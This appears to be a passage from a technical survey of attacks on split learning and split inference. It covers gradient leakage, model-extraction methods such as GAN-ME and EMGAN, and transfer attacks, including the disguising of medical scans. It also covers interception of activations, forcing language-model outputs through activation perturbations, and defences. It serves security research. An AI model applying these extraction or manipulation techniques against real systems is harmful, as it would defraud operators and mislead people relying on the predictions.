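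In the earlier two-input network, J₁ is W₁ = [[1, −1], [2, 0]]. If the server returned the gradient of the score, (1, 0.5), the client would compute the exact input gradient, W₁ᵀ(1, 0.5) = (2, −1), without seeing w₂.

A real server returns the gradient of a loss, which is the same vector multiplied by a number. That number is about −0.38 for the usual logistic loss, an input labelled A and a score of 0.5. The server therefore returns (−0.38, −0.19), and the client computes (−0.76, 0.38). FGSM uses only the signs of these values and produces the same adversarial example as before, (0.2, 0.5).

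U-shaped split learning gives the client even more. There the client computes the loss itself and sends the server a gradient v for the output of the server layers. The server returns J₂ᵀv, where J₂ is the Jacobian of the server layers. An honest client sends the v that its training loss requires, but the server cannot check this, because it has neither the labels nor the output layers. A malicious client could send a v that corresponds to raising the score of a class it has chosen, or a v with a single 1 among zeros, which would return one row of J₂. It also sees the server layers' outputs at every step. The arrangement that hides most from a malicious server therefore exposes most to a malicious client. (The server also updates its own weights using v, so strange values would disturb the training.)

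### Recovering weights and predictions

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) studied how much an attacker can learn about a hidden model from a service that returns input gradients to explain its predictions. For a linear model, one gradient is enough because it is the weight vector. For a network with one hidden layer of h units, on the order of h log h gradient queries suffice, whereas an attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of dh queries, where d is the number of inputs. In split training, the activations z are the inputs of the server layers, so the client receives the same kind of gradients, except that the loss scales them.

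In the vanilla form, where the client supplies the labels, the client can remove the scaling by sending the same activations twice in one batch with different labels. In the toy network, the server returns a gradient of −0.38w₂ for label A and 0.62w₂ for label B. Subtracting the first from the second gives w₂ exactly. The client also learns the prediction, because the factor 0.62 in the second gradient is the probability that the network assigns to class A.

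The same trick works with more classes. *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) gives the returned gradient for a single-layer server as Wᵀ(s − y), where W holds the server's weights, s lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. For a deeper server, J₂ᵀ replaces Wᵀ, where J₂ is now the Jacobian of the class scores. If the client submits the same activations once with label a and once with label b, subtracting one gradient from the other cancels s and leaves the exact gradient of the difference between the two class scores, which a targeted attack needs.

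If the client submits all C labels, it can usually recover s as well. The labels' gradients, weighted by their predicted probabilities, sum to zero, so the client looks for the probabilities that satisfy this condition. The calculation is exact only if the server layers treat each example separately. Many networks normalise activations across a batch, so the examples affect one another.

### What remains after training

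The gradient is exact only for the weights the server had at that step. The server then updates its layers, and training on other clients' data changes them further. FGSM needs just one gradient, but ten steps of PGD need ten, each from a slightly different network. A bigger obstacle is that the server sends gradients only during training, before anyone relies on the model's predictions.

Adversarial examples made with old gradients can still work on the final network. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) saved copies of a network from the three epochs before the last one (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and tested adversarial examples made on them against the final network. By both of their measures, transferability was above 0.93, where 1 would mean no loss, and it was higher than from networks trained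 separately with different random seeds. However, these networks were trained to resist attack, and the paper warns that weights change drastically early in training, which makes early perturbations useless later. A client could therefore submit a scan it wants to disguise during the last few epochs, alter it using the returned gradients, and keep the altered version, but it must already have the scan before training ends.

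He and Chang's attack on vertical split learning runs throughout training, so the attacker can adjust it as the server's weights change. The attacker maintains a single vector of false activations. For examples of the target class, it submits this vector in place of its real activations, then updates the vector using the gradient the server returns. The server layers also learn to associate the vector with the target class, so the attack is partly poisoning. With two parties, submitting the vector after training produced the target class more than 99% of the time on four datasets and 85% of the time on CIFAR-100.

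The general solution for a client that wants to attack new inputs after training is to copy the server layers. This is worthwhile only if the operator keeps those layers to itself and offers split inference, since clients that receive the complete network already have them.

### Five ways to copy the server layers

Early proponents of split learning argued that it would stop attacks in which a client in federated learning exploits the shared model. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) argued that one such attack still works in split learning with small adaptations. In this attack, a client trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, and uses the shared model to judge whether the images resemble another client's private data. The attack was designed to reveal data, but a generator trained this way can also supply images for training a substitute model.

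In March 2023 Jingtao Li, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues published *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, which describes five methods. Craft-ME starts with random noise images and uses the returned gradients to alter each one until the server layers assign it a chosen label. GAN-ME trains a generator to produce such images. GM-ME trains the substitute model both to fit the labels and to reproduce the server's gradients. Train-ME trains the substitute on only the attacker's labelled images, and SoftTrain-ME adds graded labels, derived from the gradients, that reflect how plausible each class is.

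Several of the same researchers returned to the problem a year later in *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues). For networks training from scratch, the paper treats Train-ME as the best of the five attacks when the attacker has some training data, and GAN-ME as the best when it has none.

Train-ME is the simpler of the two. The attacker keeps its copy of the client layers fixed, attaches new layers with random starting weights, and trains them on its own labelled images without using the server's gradients. The attack works because the client layers, trained on every client's data, already turn an image into useful features. The new layers only have to learn to map these features to classes, which takes far fewer images than training a whole network.

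GAN-ME replaces the missing images as follows:

1. The generator takes random numbers and a label y, and produces an image.
2. The client passes the image through f₁ and sends the activations to the server with the label y.
3. The server computes the loss and returns ∂L/∂z.
4. The client continues the backward pass through f₁ and into the generator, and adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the loss.
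5. After many repetitions, the server layers classify most of the generated images as intended. The client trains the substitute on these images and their labels.

The images do not have to be recognisable to a person. A generator trained for "frog" may produce colourful noise, as long as the server layers classify it as a frog. The generator's main weakness is mode collapse, in which it produces almost the same image every time, so the substitute is trained on few distinct examples. The images may also be less useful for adversarial purposes because a low loss means a confident prediction, so they tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes, which an attacker most needs to locate.

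### How well the adversarial examples transfer

To attack the finished network, the client joins its real layers to the substitute server layers and runs FGSM or PGD on the combination. Because the substitute produces class scores, the client can aim for a particular wrong class, which the server in Fan and colleagues' attack could not do.

The 2023 experiments used VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers, on CIFAR-10. The attacker had 1,000 training images, 2% of the full set. The substitute's accuracy on ordinary images was 92.05% with 2 layers on the server, 90.82% with 5, and 70.28% with 8. Moving from 2 server layers to 8 also reduced the success rate of FGSM from 82.7% to 37.7%. The success rate of targeted PGD, which succeeds only if the network gives the class the attacker chose, fell from 100% to 34.2%.

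Targeted PGD still succeeded 99.5% of the time with 6 of the 11 layers on the server, so a client holding the other 5 could almost always make the network give the answer it chose. Most of the decline came after that, and with 8 layers on the server the attack succeeded about a third of the time. The attacker then has to train most of the network from 1,000 images. An iterated attack also follows the substitute's gradient for many steps, which helps when the substitute is close to the original but compounds the errors when it is not.

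Even the lowest figure is serious, because a fraudster who can submit several altered scans has a usable attack if a third of them get the desired diagnosis. If a network with ten classes made mistakes at random, only one mistake in nine would produce a particular wrong class. FGSM's 82.7% with 2 server layers probably reflects the limits of FGSM more than those of the substitute, because targeted PGD never failed with the same number of layers.

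For comparison, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary federated learning in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Forty clients trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classified 93% of ordinary images but none of the images that another client had altered with ten steps of PGD. The ℓ2 budget of 4.5 was large, allowing a change of about 0.08 to each of an image's 3,072 values if spread evenly. When the attacker was an outsider who had separately trained a model by the same method, the classifier was correct on 2% of altered images. Against outsiders, accuracy was 13% on a set of face photographs and 25% on a set of news articles, while against insiders it was zero on both.

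Splitting therefore gave little protection when the server held 6 layers or fewer, since a federated client with the complete model could hardly improve on 99.5%. With 8 layers, the protection was real but partial. The two papers used different networks and attack settings, so their figures do not measure the benefit exactly.

An operator may not be able to put 8 layers on the server. In EMGAN, the operator chooses the smallest number of client layers that keeps a server from reconstructing the clients' images too accurately. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, this rule puts 6 layers on the client and 5 on the server, which is well within the range where targeted PGD almost always succeeded.

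### Stable and changing server layers

Gradient-based methods work well only if the gradients are consistent. In fine-tuning, the network starts from pretrained weights and the server layers change little, so the attacker can send many queries and treat the returned gradients as coming from one function. In training from scratch, the server layers change so much that the same query returns very different gradients at different epochs. Li and colleagues report that, in that setting, earlier gradient-based attacks produced substitute models more than 40 percentage points less accurate than the target.

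Their solution is to train the substitute from the first epoch instead of waiting until the end. They expected changing gradients to help, because a generator that follows a changing network produces more varied images over time. In their tests, a substitute trained from the start learned more slowly with changing gradients than with consistent ones but ended up more accurate. Substitutes whose training started after 50, 100 or 150 epochs improved quickly at first and then levelled off at a lower accuracy.

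EMGAN also alternates between ten generators, which reduces mode collapse, and mixes the generated images with real ones, or with each other if the attacker has no real images. The attacker sends the mixtures to the server and uses the returned gradients to train the generators to keep the mixtures recognisable. In the main test, five clients, one of them malicious, trained VGG-11 from scratch for 200 epochs with 5 layers on the server. With EMGAN, an attacker with no images obtained a substitute model with 81.25% accuracy, compared with 45.45% for GAN-ME. Most of the gain came from starting early, which raised the accuracy to 74.06% by itself.

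The gradients matter much less when the attacker has a few real images. The table gives the substitute model's accuracy for three sizes of the attacker's dataset. The two versions of Train-ME use no gradients from the server.

| Attacker's images | Train-ME (%) | Train-ME, started early (%) | EMGAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.71 | 76.34 | 83.65 |
| 100 | 80.78 | 82.00 | 84.35 |
| 200 | 83.35 | 84.56 | 85.85 |

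EMGAN was about 7 points ahead of the early-starting version of Train-ME with 50 images and about 1 point ahead with 200. When an attacker has 200 images or more, the danger comes mainly from the trained client layers it holds, so an operator would gain little even if it could hide the gradients. An attacker with no data, however, needs the gradients.

Which attack works better also depends on whether the clients have the same classes of images. When each client had only two of the ten classes, the attacker that used its own 50 images obtained a substitute with 19.49% accuracy, about what a classifier would score if it recognised only those two classes. This is because the algorithm gives the generated images the same labels as the attacker's real ones. The version without real data draws labels from all ten classes, and its substitute reached 65.47%, slightly better than the 63.25% of the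 network it was copying. That network was about 7 points less accurate than the one trained alongside the attacker with real images, perhaps because the server was learning from the attacker's generated images, though the random assignment of classes to clients could also explain the gap.

Having more clients did not protect the server in these tests. With 50 clients, substitutes reached nearly 88% whether the attacker used 50 images or none. But Li and colleagues lengthened training to 2,000 epochs so that the attacker still took part in about 200. When ten clients all took part in each of only 200 epochs, the substitute built from 50 images reached 78.28%, below the 83.65% reached with five clients. The longer training may therefore have helped the attacker more than the extra clients did.

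Li and colleagues name adversarial attacks as one of the attacker's goals, but they measure only accuracy and how often the substitute and target agree on ordinary images. Neither reliably predicts whether adversarial examples made on the substitute will also fool the target. *Going Further* (2023) tracked a larger substitute, the image classifier ResNet-50, as it trained on CIFAR-10, and used it to attack ten target models. Late in training, the substitute's accuracy rose while its adversarial examples became less successful against all ten targets. A substitute with 84% accuracy might therefore produce more effective attacks than one with 86%, and EMGAN's improvement over Train-ME may not make the attacks more successful.

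Fine-tuning is more favourable to an attacker, and it is also how organisations use split learning with language models. Liu and colleagues describe methods that update only a small subset of a model's weights, which would keep most of the server's weights fixed. If the starting model is public, as Qwen and DeepSeek are, a client can download the original server layers and then has to learn only what fine-tuning changed. That should make a good substitute easy to obtain, but EMGAN's experiments involved only image classifiers, and the attack weakened as the number of server layers or classes grew, both of which are much larger in a language model.

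### Withholding predictions and weakening the client layers

In the vanilla form, an operator can refuse to return predictions during training. This does not protect against Train-ME, which needs no predictions, or against the methods that use gradients. A client that is allowed to submit the same activations with several labels can reconstruct the predictions anyway. The policy also prevents clients from checking how well the network performs on their own data, and it has to end when the network goes into service if the clients need its predictions.

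The operator does not have this option in the U-shaped form. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the server returns the final class scores so that clients can compute the loss privately. Training would stop if the server stopped returning those scores.

The 2023 paper proposes a different defence, L1 regularisation of the client layers. During training, the parties add a penalty, λΣ|w|, to the loss, where the sum runs over the client layers' weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty drives many of these weights to zero, so the client layers extract fewer useful features. This leaves more of the feature extraction to the server layers, and an attacker has to learn more from the same images.

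The toy network shows that reducing the penalty does not by itself protect anything. If the client halves every weight in W₁ and the server doubles w₂, the penalty falls by half, but the score, the input gradient and the attacker's task are unchanged. Protection has to come from the client layers losing features that are also useful to honest participants. EMGAN, several of whose authors had proposed the defence, states that the defence "sacrifices model accuracy significantly".

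It is also unclear whether L1 regularisation prevents adversarial attacks. The 2023 paper reports that it makes substitutes less accurate, but gives no results for transfer attacks under it. Targeted PGD still succeeded 99.5% of the time with 6 server layers, so a substitute can probably lose some accuracy before the attack becomes less successful. The client also still receives exact gradients during training with regularisation.

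Li and colleagues suggest that the server return gradients only when a client's loss exceeds some multiple of the average. An attacker's loss is usually lower than an honest client's, because the attacker trains on a few images that the network soon memorises, or on generated images designed to have a low loss. This defence reduced the accuracy of EMGAN's substitute to 75% with real images and 38% without. It fails if honest clients also have little data, as phones often do, because the server then can't distinguish their losses from the attacker's. A client that knew the rule could probably evade it by mixing mislabelled images into each batch to raise its average loss.

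More recent work has often addressed related problems. *Model Rake* (2025) defends against a server that copies the client layers. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a client that copies the part of the network it cannot see. The client behaves honestly throughout training, then trains a substitute for that part on labelled examples and uses it to design fixed distortions of its own features and weights. These distortions reduced the accuracy of the joint predictions by 34.49% on average. This agrees with the 2023 finding that a client can do serious harm with a substitute after training has ended, although this attacker is also allowed to change its own layers.

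Other researchers try to prove who owns a model after someone has copied it. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) lets both the clients and the server verify ownership. Dai and colleagues have the server add a second gradient to the one it returns, much as Fan and colleagues' attacker does, so that the client layers acquire a hidden statistical mark. The client therefore no longer receives the exact gradient of its loss. But the server keeps the addition small relative to that gradient to avoid detection, so most of the gradient's signs, which are all that FGSM uses, should stay the same. Watermarks may deter a client from selling a stolen model, but they are little use against one that keeps its substitute private and submits only altered images, because the owner never gets a copy to inspect.

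## How altering activations in transit changes a prediction

In split inference, the client sends z = f₁(x) to the server for each new case. An interceptor who controls the link can instead send z + δ, choosing δ so that the server's prediction f₂(z + δ) is wrong. The attack doesn't change the input x, so a hospital checking its archived scan later would find nothing unusual. By contrast, the server and client attacks described so far mostly leave an altered image behind.

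The interceptor needs the gradient ∂L/∂z, which depends on z and the server layers, so it doesn't need to know the client layers. Split inference doesn't transmit this gradient, so the interceptor has to calculate or estimate it. In the toy network, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is w₂ = (1, 0.5), so lowering both activations lowers the score, whatever W₁ is.

If the server returns its prediction over the same link, an interceptor who can alter traffic in both directions can change the prediction on its way back, which is easier than altering the activations. Altering activations therefore matters mainly when the server's owner acts on the prediction directly, as an insurer might, or when the attacker can alter only the traffic going to the server.

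### Ten ways to choose the change

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia, September 2023) reports the most detailed test of this attack, on image classifiers divided between a mobile device and a nearby or cloud server. In its threat model, the device sends its activations over a wireless network, and an attacker eavesdrops on them and crafts an altered version. The attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, but the change δ must have a norm within a set limit.

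They tried ten published algorithms, which differ in how much the attacker must learn from the server.

| Algorithm | What it needs | Norm | How it chooses δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | ℓ∞ | Takes one step along the gradient's signs |
| Basic Iterative Method | Gradients | ℓ∞ | Repeats FGSM in several steps |
| Momentum Iterative Method | Gradients | ℓ∞ | Does the same, but earlier gradients also influence each step |
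| PGD | Gradients | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | Takes repeated steps from a random start |
| NES | Class scores | ℓ∞ | Estimates the gradient from the scores of trial inputs |
| N-Attack | Class scores | ℓ∞ | Learns a distribution of random noise that tends to succeed |
| Square Attack | Class scores | ℓ∞ | Tries square-shaped changes at random positions |
| Evolutionary Attack | Top label | ℓ2 | Shrinks a successful change by evolutionary search |
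| Sign-OPT | Top label | ℓ2 | Estimates only the sign of the slope in each trial direction |
| Triangle Attack | Top label | ℓ2 | Uses the geometry of triangles in a smaller search space |

The four gradient attacks assume that the interceptor has an exact copy of the server layers, which is realistic if the operator uses a public model without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues did not test substitute models, reasoning that every network has its own activations and an attacker might need impractically many substitutes. *Exploiting Edge Features*, the 2025 study of networks divided among devices, gives some reason to doubt that reasoning, since leaked features made its substitutes much more effective.

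The other six algorithms need no copy of the server layers, but they need the server's answers to many trial activations. The interceptor would have to hold back the client's message, submit altered versions one after another and read each reply. Meanwhile, the client would be waiting for an answer, and the server would receive a burst of almost identical requests.

### Comparing attacks on pixels and activations

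For each network, Zhang and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, so the success rate without an attack was zero. They ran the same algorithms on the pixels and on the activations, using the same ε for both.

Their first experiment ran all ten algorithms with ε = 0.01 on only one network, ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier with an added layer that compresses the activations. Every algorithm succeeded more often on the pixels, and the average gap was 57.49%. The second experiment ran only PGD, N-Attack and Triangle Attack, with ε = 0.003, on six architectures (VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, each with and without a compression layer). The average gap was 58.33%.

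These gaps appear to be percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. It describes success on the input as 57.49% higher in one place and success on the activations as 57.49% lower in another. Both cannot be true in relative terms, because if the input rate is 57.49% higher, the activation rate is only 36.5% lower. The paper also gives 7.47% for a fall in accuracy from 77.47% to 70.01%, which matches the difference in points (7.46) much more closely than the relative fall (9.6%). The figure of 58.33% presumably follows the same convention.

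A gap of 57.49 points means attacks on the activations succeeded at most 42.51% of the time on average, since the success rate of attacks on the pixels cannot exceed 100%. The largest gap was 88 points, for Triangle Attack. Square Attack, Evolutionary Attack and Triangle Attack had the lowest success rates on activations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these attacks search in fewer dimensions. The three algorithms were also developed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object. Compressed activations may lack that structure, so part of the gap may be due to the choice of algorithm.

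ε also means different things under the two norms. Under the max norm, ε = 0.01 allows each pixel to change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255. For the ℓ2 attacks, Zhang and colleagues define ε as the mean squared change, so the same value allows a typical change of √0.01 = 0.1 per pixel, ten times as much. The average therefore combines attacks of very different sizes, although this does not bias the comparison between pixels and activations for any one algorithm.

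### Why equal ε is not equal power

A change of 0.01 to an activation is not directly comparable to a change of 0.01 to a pixel, because activations have no fixed scale. Giving both attacks the same numerical budget can therefore make activations look safer than the input, as it does in the toy network. The network's activations are (0.1, 0.8) and its score is 0.5. An interceptor who may change each activation by up to 0.2 does best to lower both, which reduces the score by 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.3. The score falls to 0.2 and the prediction is still class A. The earlier attack on the input, also with a budget of 0.2, moved the score to −0.1 and flipped the class.

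Dividing every weight in W₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 changes the activations to (0.01, 0.08) and w₂ to (10, 5), but the score is still 10 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.5. The network computes the same function, so the input attack still moves the score to −0.1. But changing each activation by 0.2 now moves the score by 0.2 × 15 = 3, from 0.5 to −2.5, which makes the activations look far more vulnerable than the input.

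Deep networks allow the same rescaling wherever the cut follows a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the next layer can undo the change. The gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured therefore depend partly on how large each network's activations happen to be. (Their theoretical argument that activations are more robust uses a different measure, the loss of information about the correct label.)

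A fairer budget would compare the change with the size of the activations. Engineers who study wireless links do this by dividing the power of the added noise by the power of the signal, where power is the sum of the squared values. In the original toy network, the change of 0.2 per activation has a power of 0.08 and the signal has a power of 0.65, so the ratio is about 12%, or −9 decibels. In the rescaled network, the same change has about 12 times the power of the signal, or +11 decibels. If the interceptor had to keep to the 12% ratio, the score would fall to 0.2 in both networks.

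### What an interceptor can send without a limit

Suppose an altered input x′ fools the complete network. The client would compute the activations f₁(x′) from this input, and an interceptor can send the server the same activations by adding δ = f₁(x′) − f₁(x) to the original activations f₁(x). If δ is allowed to be large enough, the interceptor can therefore cause every error that an adversarial input can cause. The interceptor can also send activations that no input would produce, so an attack on the input can be stronger only if the interceptor's changes are limited.

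In the original toy network, the adversarial input (0.2, 0.5) produces activations of (−0.3, 0.4), so the interceptor needs to change each activation by 0.4 to reproduce them. A budget of 0.4 per activation is enough to reproduce the effect of any input change of up to 0.2 per coordinate, because W₁ at most doubles the largest change. In a deeper network, the required budget depends on how strongly the client layers amplify changes, and it may be many times the input budget.

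An interceptor that can change the activations without limit can record those from another patient's scan, one that does show a tumour, and send them in place of the current patient's. This requires no adversarial example, gradients, trial queries or knowledge of either half of the network, and it should work about as often as the server correctly recognises tumours. Message authentication would block both kinds of substitution on the link, since the server could detect altered or old messages.

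An attacker who alters a photograph has a practical reason to keep ε small, because a person might notice a large change. People do not inspect activations, so δ does not have to be small to escape notice. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody can observe the perturbation, and their norm limits let them compare changes of similar magnitude in images and activations. They acknowledge that activations have no explicit bound except the range of numbers a computer can represent.

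Even under these limits, attacking the pixels was not always clearly more effective than attacking the activations. At ε = 0.05, on a ResNet50 without an added compression layer, Triangle Attack succeeded only 0.25 points more often on the pixels, although the gap for Square Attack was still 55.8 points. An attacker on the link may also be able to make much larger changes, so the large gaps at small budgets show how sensitive the server layers are but provide little evidence about whether an unprotected connection is safe.

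### Activations of language models

Language models illustrate the containment argument well because a person can type only whole tokens (words or pieces of words), while activations can take almost any value. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) altered activations directly after the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. A client that held only this layer would send these activations to the server. Fort set no norm limit and used gradients to search for a change that would make the model continue a random text with a randomly chosen sequence of tokens.

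The longest sequence that the attack could force in half of all attempts grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose activations it controlled:

t_max = κa

Here a is the number of controlled tokens and κ is a constant for each model. For Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 120, so changing the activations of one token could control about 120 tokens of output. For the much smaller Pythia-70M, κ was 24. When Fort instead replaced tokens in that model's input, controlling one output token took about eight replacements.

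Fort explains the difference by counting bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 gives an attacker about 16 bits of control, whereas the activations for one token in Pythia-70M are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. The attack needed about 22 bits of control over the activations for each bit of output it determined. In terms of the containment argument, each token corresponds to one list of activations, and these lists are a tiny fraction of all possible lists.

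Placing unaltered tokens between the altered activations and the output offered limited protection. In Pythia-70M, the attack was equally strong with up to 100 tokens in between, and with about 2,000 it could still dictate about eight output tokens. All these tests used exact gradients of the complete model, which an interceptor would have only if the model's weights were public or stolen.

*The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment with split language models, in which the attacker was a dishonest participant instead of an interceptor. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the participant's activations reduced task success from between 70.83% and 98.33% to 2.96% on average. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

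### Attacks over a wireless link

Some of the most recent measurements come from semantic communication, a form of radio transmission that closely resembles split inference. The sender's neural network turns an image into a short list of features, and the receiver's network uses them to make a prediction. An attacker with a transmitter can add its own signal to the sender's, but it usually has to choose δ without knowing z. This doesn't matter in the toy network, where lowering both activations is the best choice for every input, but in a real network the best direction varies with the input.

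Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, measured how much this ignorance weakens an attack in a simulated system. One attack used a neural network to generate noise without seeing the message, and the other used PGD with full knowledge of the system and the input. They ran 600 test cases based on 20 images, limiting peak noise to between 10% and about 32% of the signal's power (−10 to −5 decibels). PGD caused wrong outputs in 291 cases, and the generated noise did so in 241 on average. On CIFAR-10 they succeeded in 232 and 228 of 300 cases, respectively, but on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, PGD succeeded in 59 cases and the generated noise in 13.

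The same work used software that can prove a network's answer correct for a range of inputs. The software proved that no permitted noise could change the answer in 263 cases and left 46 undecided. Each test case allowed only a narrow range of the noise that the generator could produce, so the proofs do not cover an interceptor who may send anything within the power limit. Each case also allowed some blurring of the image and ordinary radio noise, so the failures are not entirely due to the attacker.

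Le and colleagues limit the noise because a monitor at the receiver could easily detect very strong noise. Relaxing the limit helped the attacker. In a separate set of 300 cases, PGD found 65 wrong outputs at −5 decibels and 123 at +5 decibels, where the limit allows noise with about three times the signal's power.

Even a modestly powered attack can sharply reduce accuracy on harder classification tasks. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) tested over-the-air attacks on CIFAR-100, with the attacker's power 5 decibels below a reference level. An undefended system classified about 19% of images correctly. Training on adversarial examples raised this to about 33%.

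A relay has more control than a nearby transmitter because it receives the sender's signal and determines what gets passed on. Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener (2026), in *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay*, simulated a dishonest relay that carries CIFAR-10 images, each encoded as 16 complex numbers. An honest relay raises accuracy by up to 42 percentage points on poor connections. The dishonest relay has access to the receiver's classifier and uses it before the attack to train a small neural network that calculates a change for each incoming signal. During the attack, it needs no labels or further gradients, and it keeps its total transmission power at the normal level.

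Classification accuracy fell by up to 89.42% relative to the system without an attack. In the worst case, the receiver was therefore right at most 10.58% of the time, about what guessing among the ten classes would give. When Sagduyu and colleagues penalised large changes more heavily, the attack weakened mainly on very noisy connections and remained effective on better ones. The attack worked even though the receiver also got a copy of the signal directly from the sender, which the relay could not alter.

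## How the position of the cut and compression affect robustness

An operator who splits a network has to decide where to cut it and how many activations to send across the cut. Engineers usually make both choices to save computation and traffic, but Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* that the choices also affect robustness. The paper reports the interception experiments described in the previous section and adds a theory. Its two main claims are that activations from deeper layers are harder to attack, and that smaller representations are harder to attack until compression reduces accuracy too much. The experiments mostly support both claims for an interceptor with a fixed perturbation budget, but the proofs do not explain the results.

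### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Y and the activations T of some layer, it is

I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it before T is known, and H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With ten equally common digits, H(Y) is ln 10, or about 2.30. If the activations always determine the digit, their mutual information with the label is also about 2.30. If they determine only whether the digit is odd or even, five possibilities remain, so the mutual information is ln 10 − ln 5, or about 0.69.

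Each layer of a network sees only the output of the layer before it, an arrangement that mathematicians call a Markov chain. Information about the label that one layer loses is therefore gone for all later layers. This is the data processing inequality, and for an input X and a prediction Ŷ it gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) used these quantities to argue that a good layer should discard as much of the input as possible while keeping what is relevant to the label. This means minimising I(X;T) − β·I(Y;T), where β sets the weight of label information relative to compression.

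### The argument about depth

Zhang and colleagues use I(Y;T) as their measure of a layer's robustness, because it limits how much the final prediction can reveal about the label. They then compare two attacks. One alters the input to X_adv, which produces activations T′. The other leaves the input alone and alters the activations to T_adv. They define distortion as the label information lost between the input and the activations, and the proof assumes that both attacks cause the same distortion D:

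1. For the attack on the input, D = I(X_adv;Y) − I(Y;T′).
2. For the attack on the activations, D = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T_adv).
3. Setting the two equal gives I(Y;T′) = I(Y;T_adv) − [I(X;Y) − I(X_adv;Y)].
4. The altered input cannot contain more label information than the original, so the bracket is zero or more, and I(Y;T′) ≤ I(Y;T_adv).

Attacking the input therefore leaves less label information than attacking the activations. Replacing the input with an earlier layer gives the claim about depth.

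The algebra is correct, but D counts different losses in the two cases. Suppose the original input holds 2.3 units of label information. An attack on the input destroys 0.5 of them, and the client layers then lose another 0.2, leaving 1.6. Only the 0.2 counts as distortion, because step 1 starts from the altered input. An attack on the activations with the same distortion leaves 2.1. The attack on the input does more damage only because D excludes the first 0.5. If D included every loss since the original input, both attacks would leave the same amount of information at equal distortion.

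The experiments also hold a different quantity constant than the proof does, because Zhang and colleagues give both attacks the same ε. The proof does not relate ε to the amount of information an attack destroys. Mutual information cannot relate the two, because it is unaffected by the kind of rescaling that reversed which attack looked stronger at a given ε in the toy network.

Others had already identified this limitation. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) constructs pairs of networks that score the same on the bottleneck objective even though one has clearly better representations. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) adds a term for how sensitive the activations are to small changes in the input. That term also ignores the scale of the activations, so it can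 help with altered images but doesn't measure how much damage a perturbation of size ε by an interceptor would do.

### When the attacker knows the label

Step 4 assumes that the altered input depends on the label only through the original input. FGSM and PGD often break this assumption because they use the true label to calculate the loss. In the toy network, FGSM with a budget of 0.2 adds (−0.2, +0.2) to every input labelled A and (+0.2, −0.2) to every input labelled B, so the change encodes the label.

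Networks can learn to infer the label from this code. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a network trained on FGSM examples classified new FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, an effect it calls label leaking. It recommends calculating the attack from the network's most likely predicted label instead of the true label. This would also fix step 4, because the altered input would then depend only on the original input and the network.

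If the original image fully determines its label, knowing the label gives the attacker no extra information, and step 4 still holds. Step 4 can fail when the image leaves the label uncertain, as when a scan's label comes from a later biopsy. In the version for deeper layers, it can fail even when the image determines the label, because an early layer may have lost some information about the label and an attacker who uses the true label can put some of it back.

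### The argument about compression

For the second claim, Zhang and colleagues use a known result about estimating mutual information from n examples. The error of the estimate is at most on the order of |T||Y|/√n, where |T| and |Y| are the numbers of different values that the activations and the label can take. They reason that an attacker wants the worst case, and therefore write

I(Y;T_adv) = I*(Y;T) − O(|T||Y|/√n)

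Here I* is the best value the architecture could achieve. A smaller representation reduces the error term, which should improve robustness, but it may also reduce I*.

However, the error term covers the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample and does not model an attacker. The formula also omits ε, the limit on how much the attacker can change each activation, so it predicts the same damage whether that limit is 0.001 or 1. Finally, it treats an upper limit on the error as its exact value, although an error of at most 5 may well be 0.1.

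The limit is too loose to be informative in any case. Ten binary activations have 1,024 possible combinations. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and roughly 1.28 million training images, the error term is 1,024 × 1,000/√1,280,000, or about 905, while the label contains at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, nats of information. An eleventh activation would double the error term. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggest using an effective number of values instead, 2 to the power I(X;T), but this is also huge when almost every image produces its own activations.

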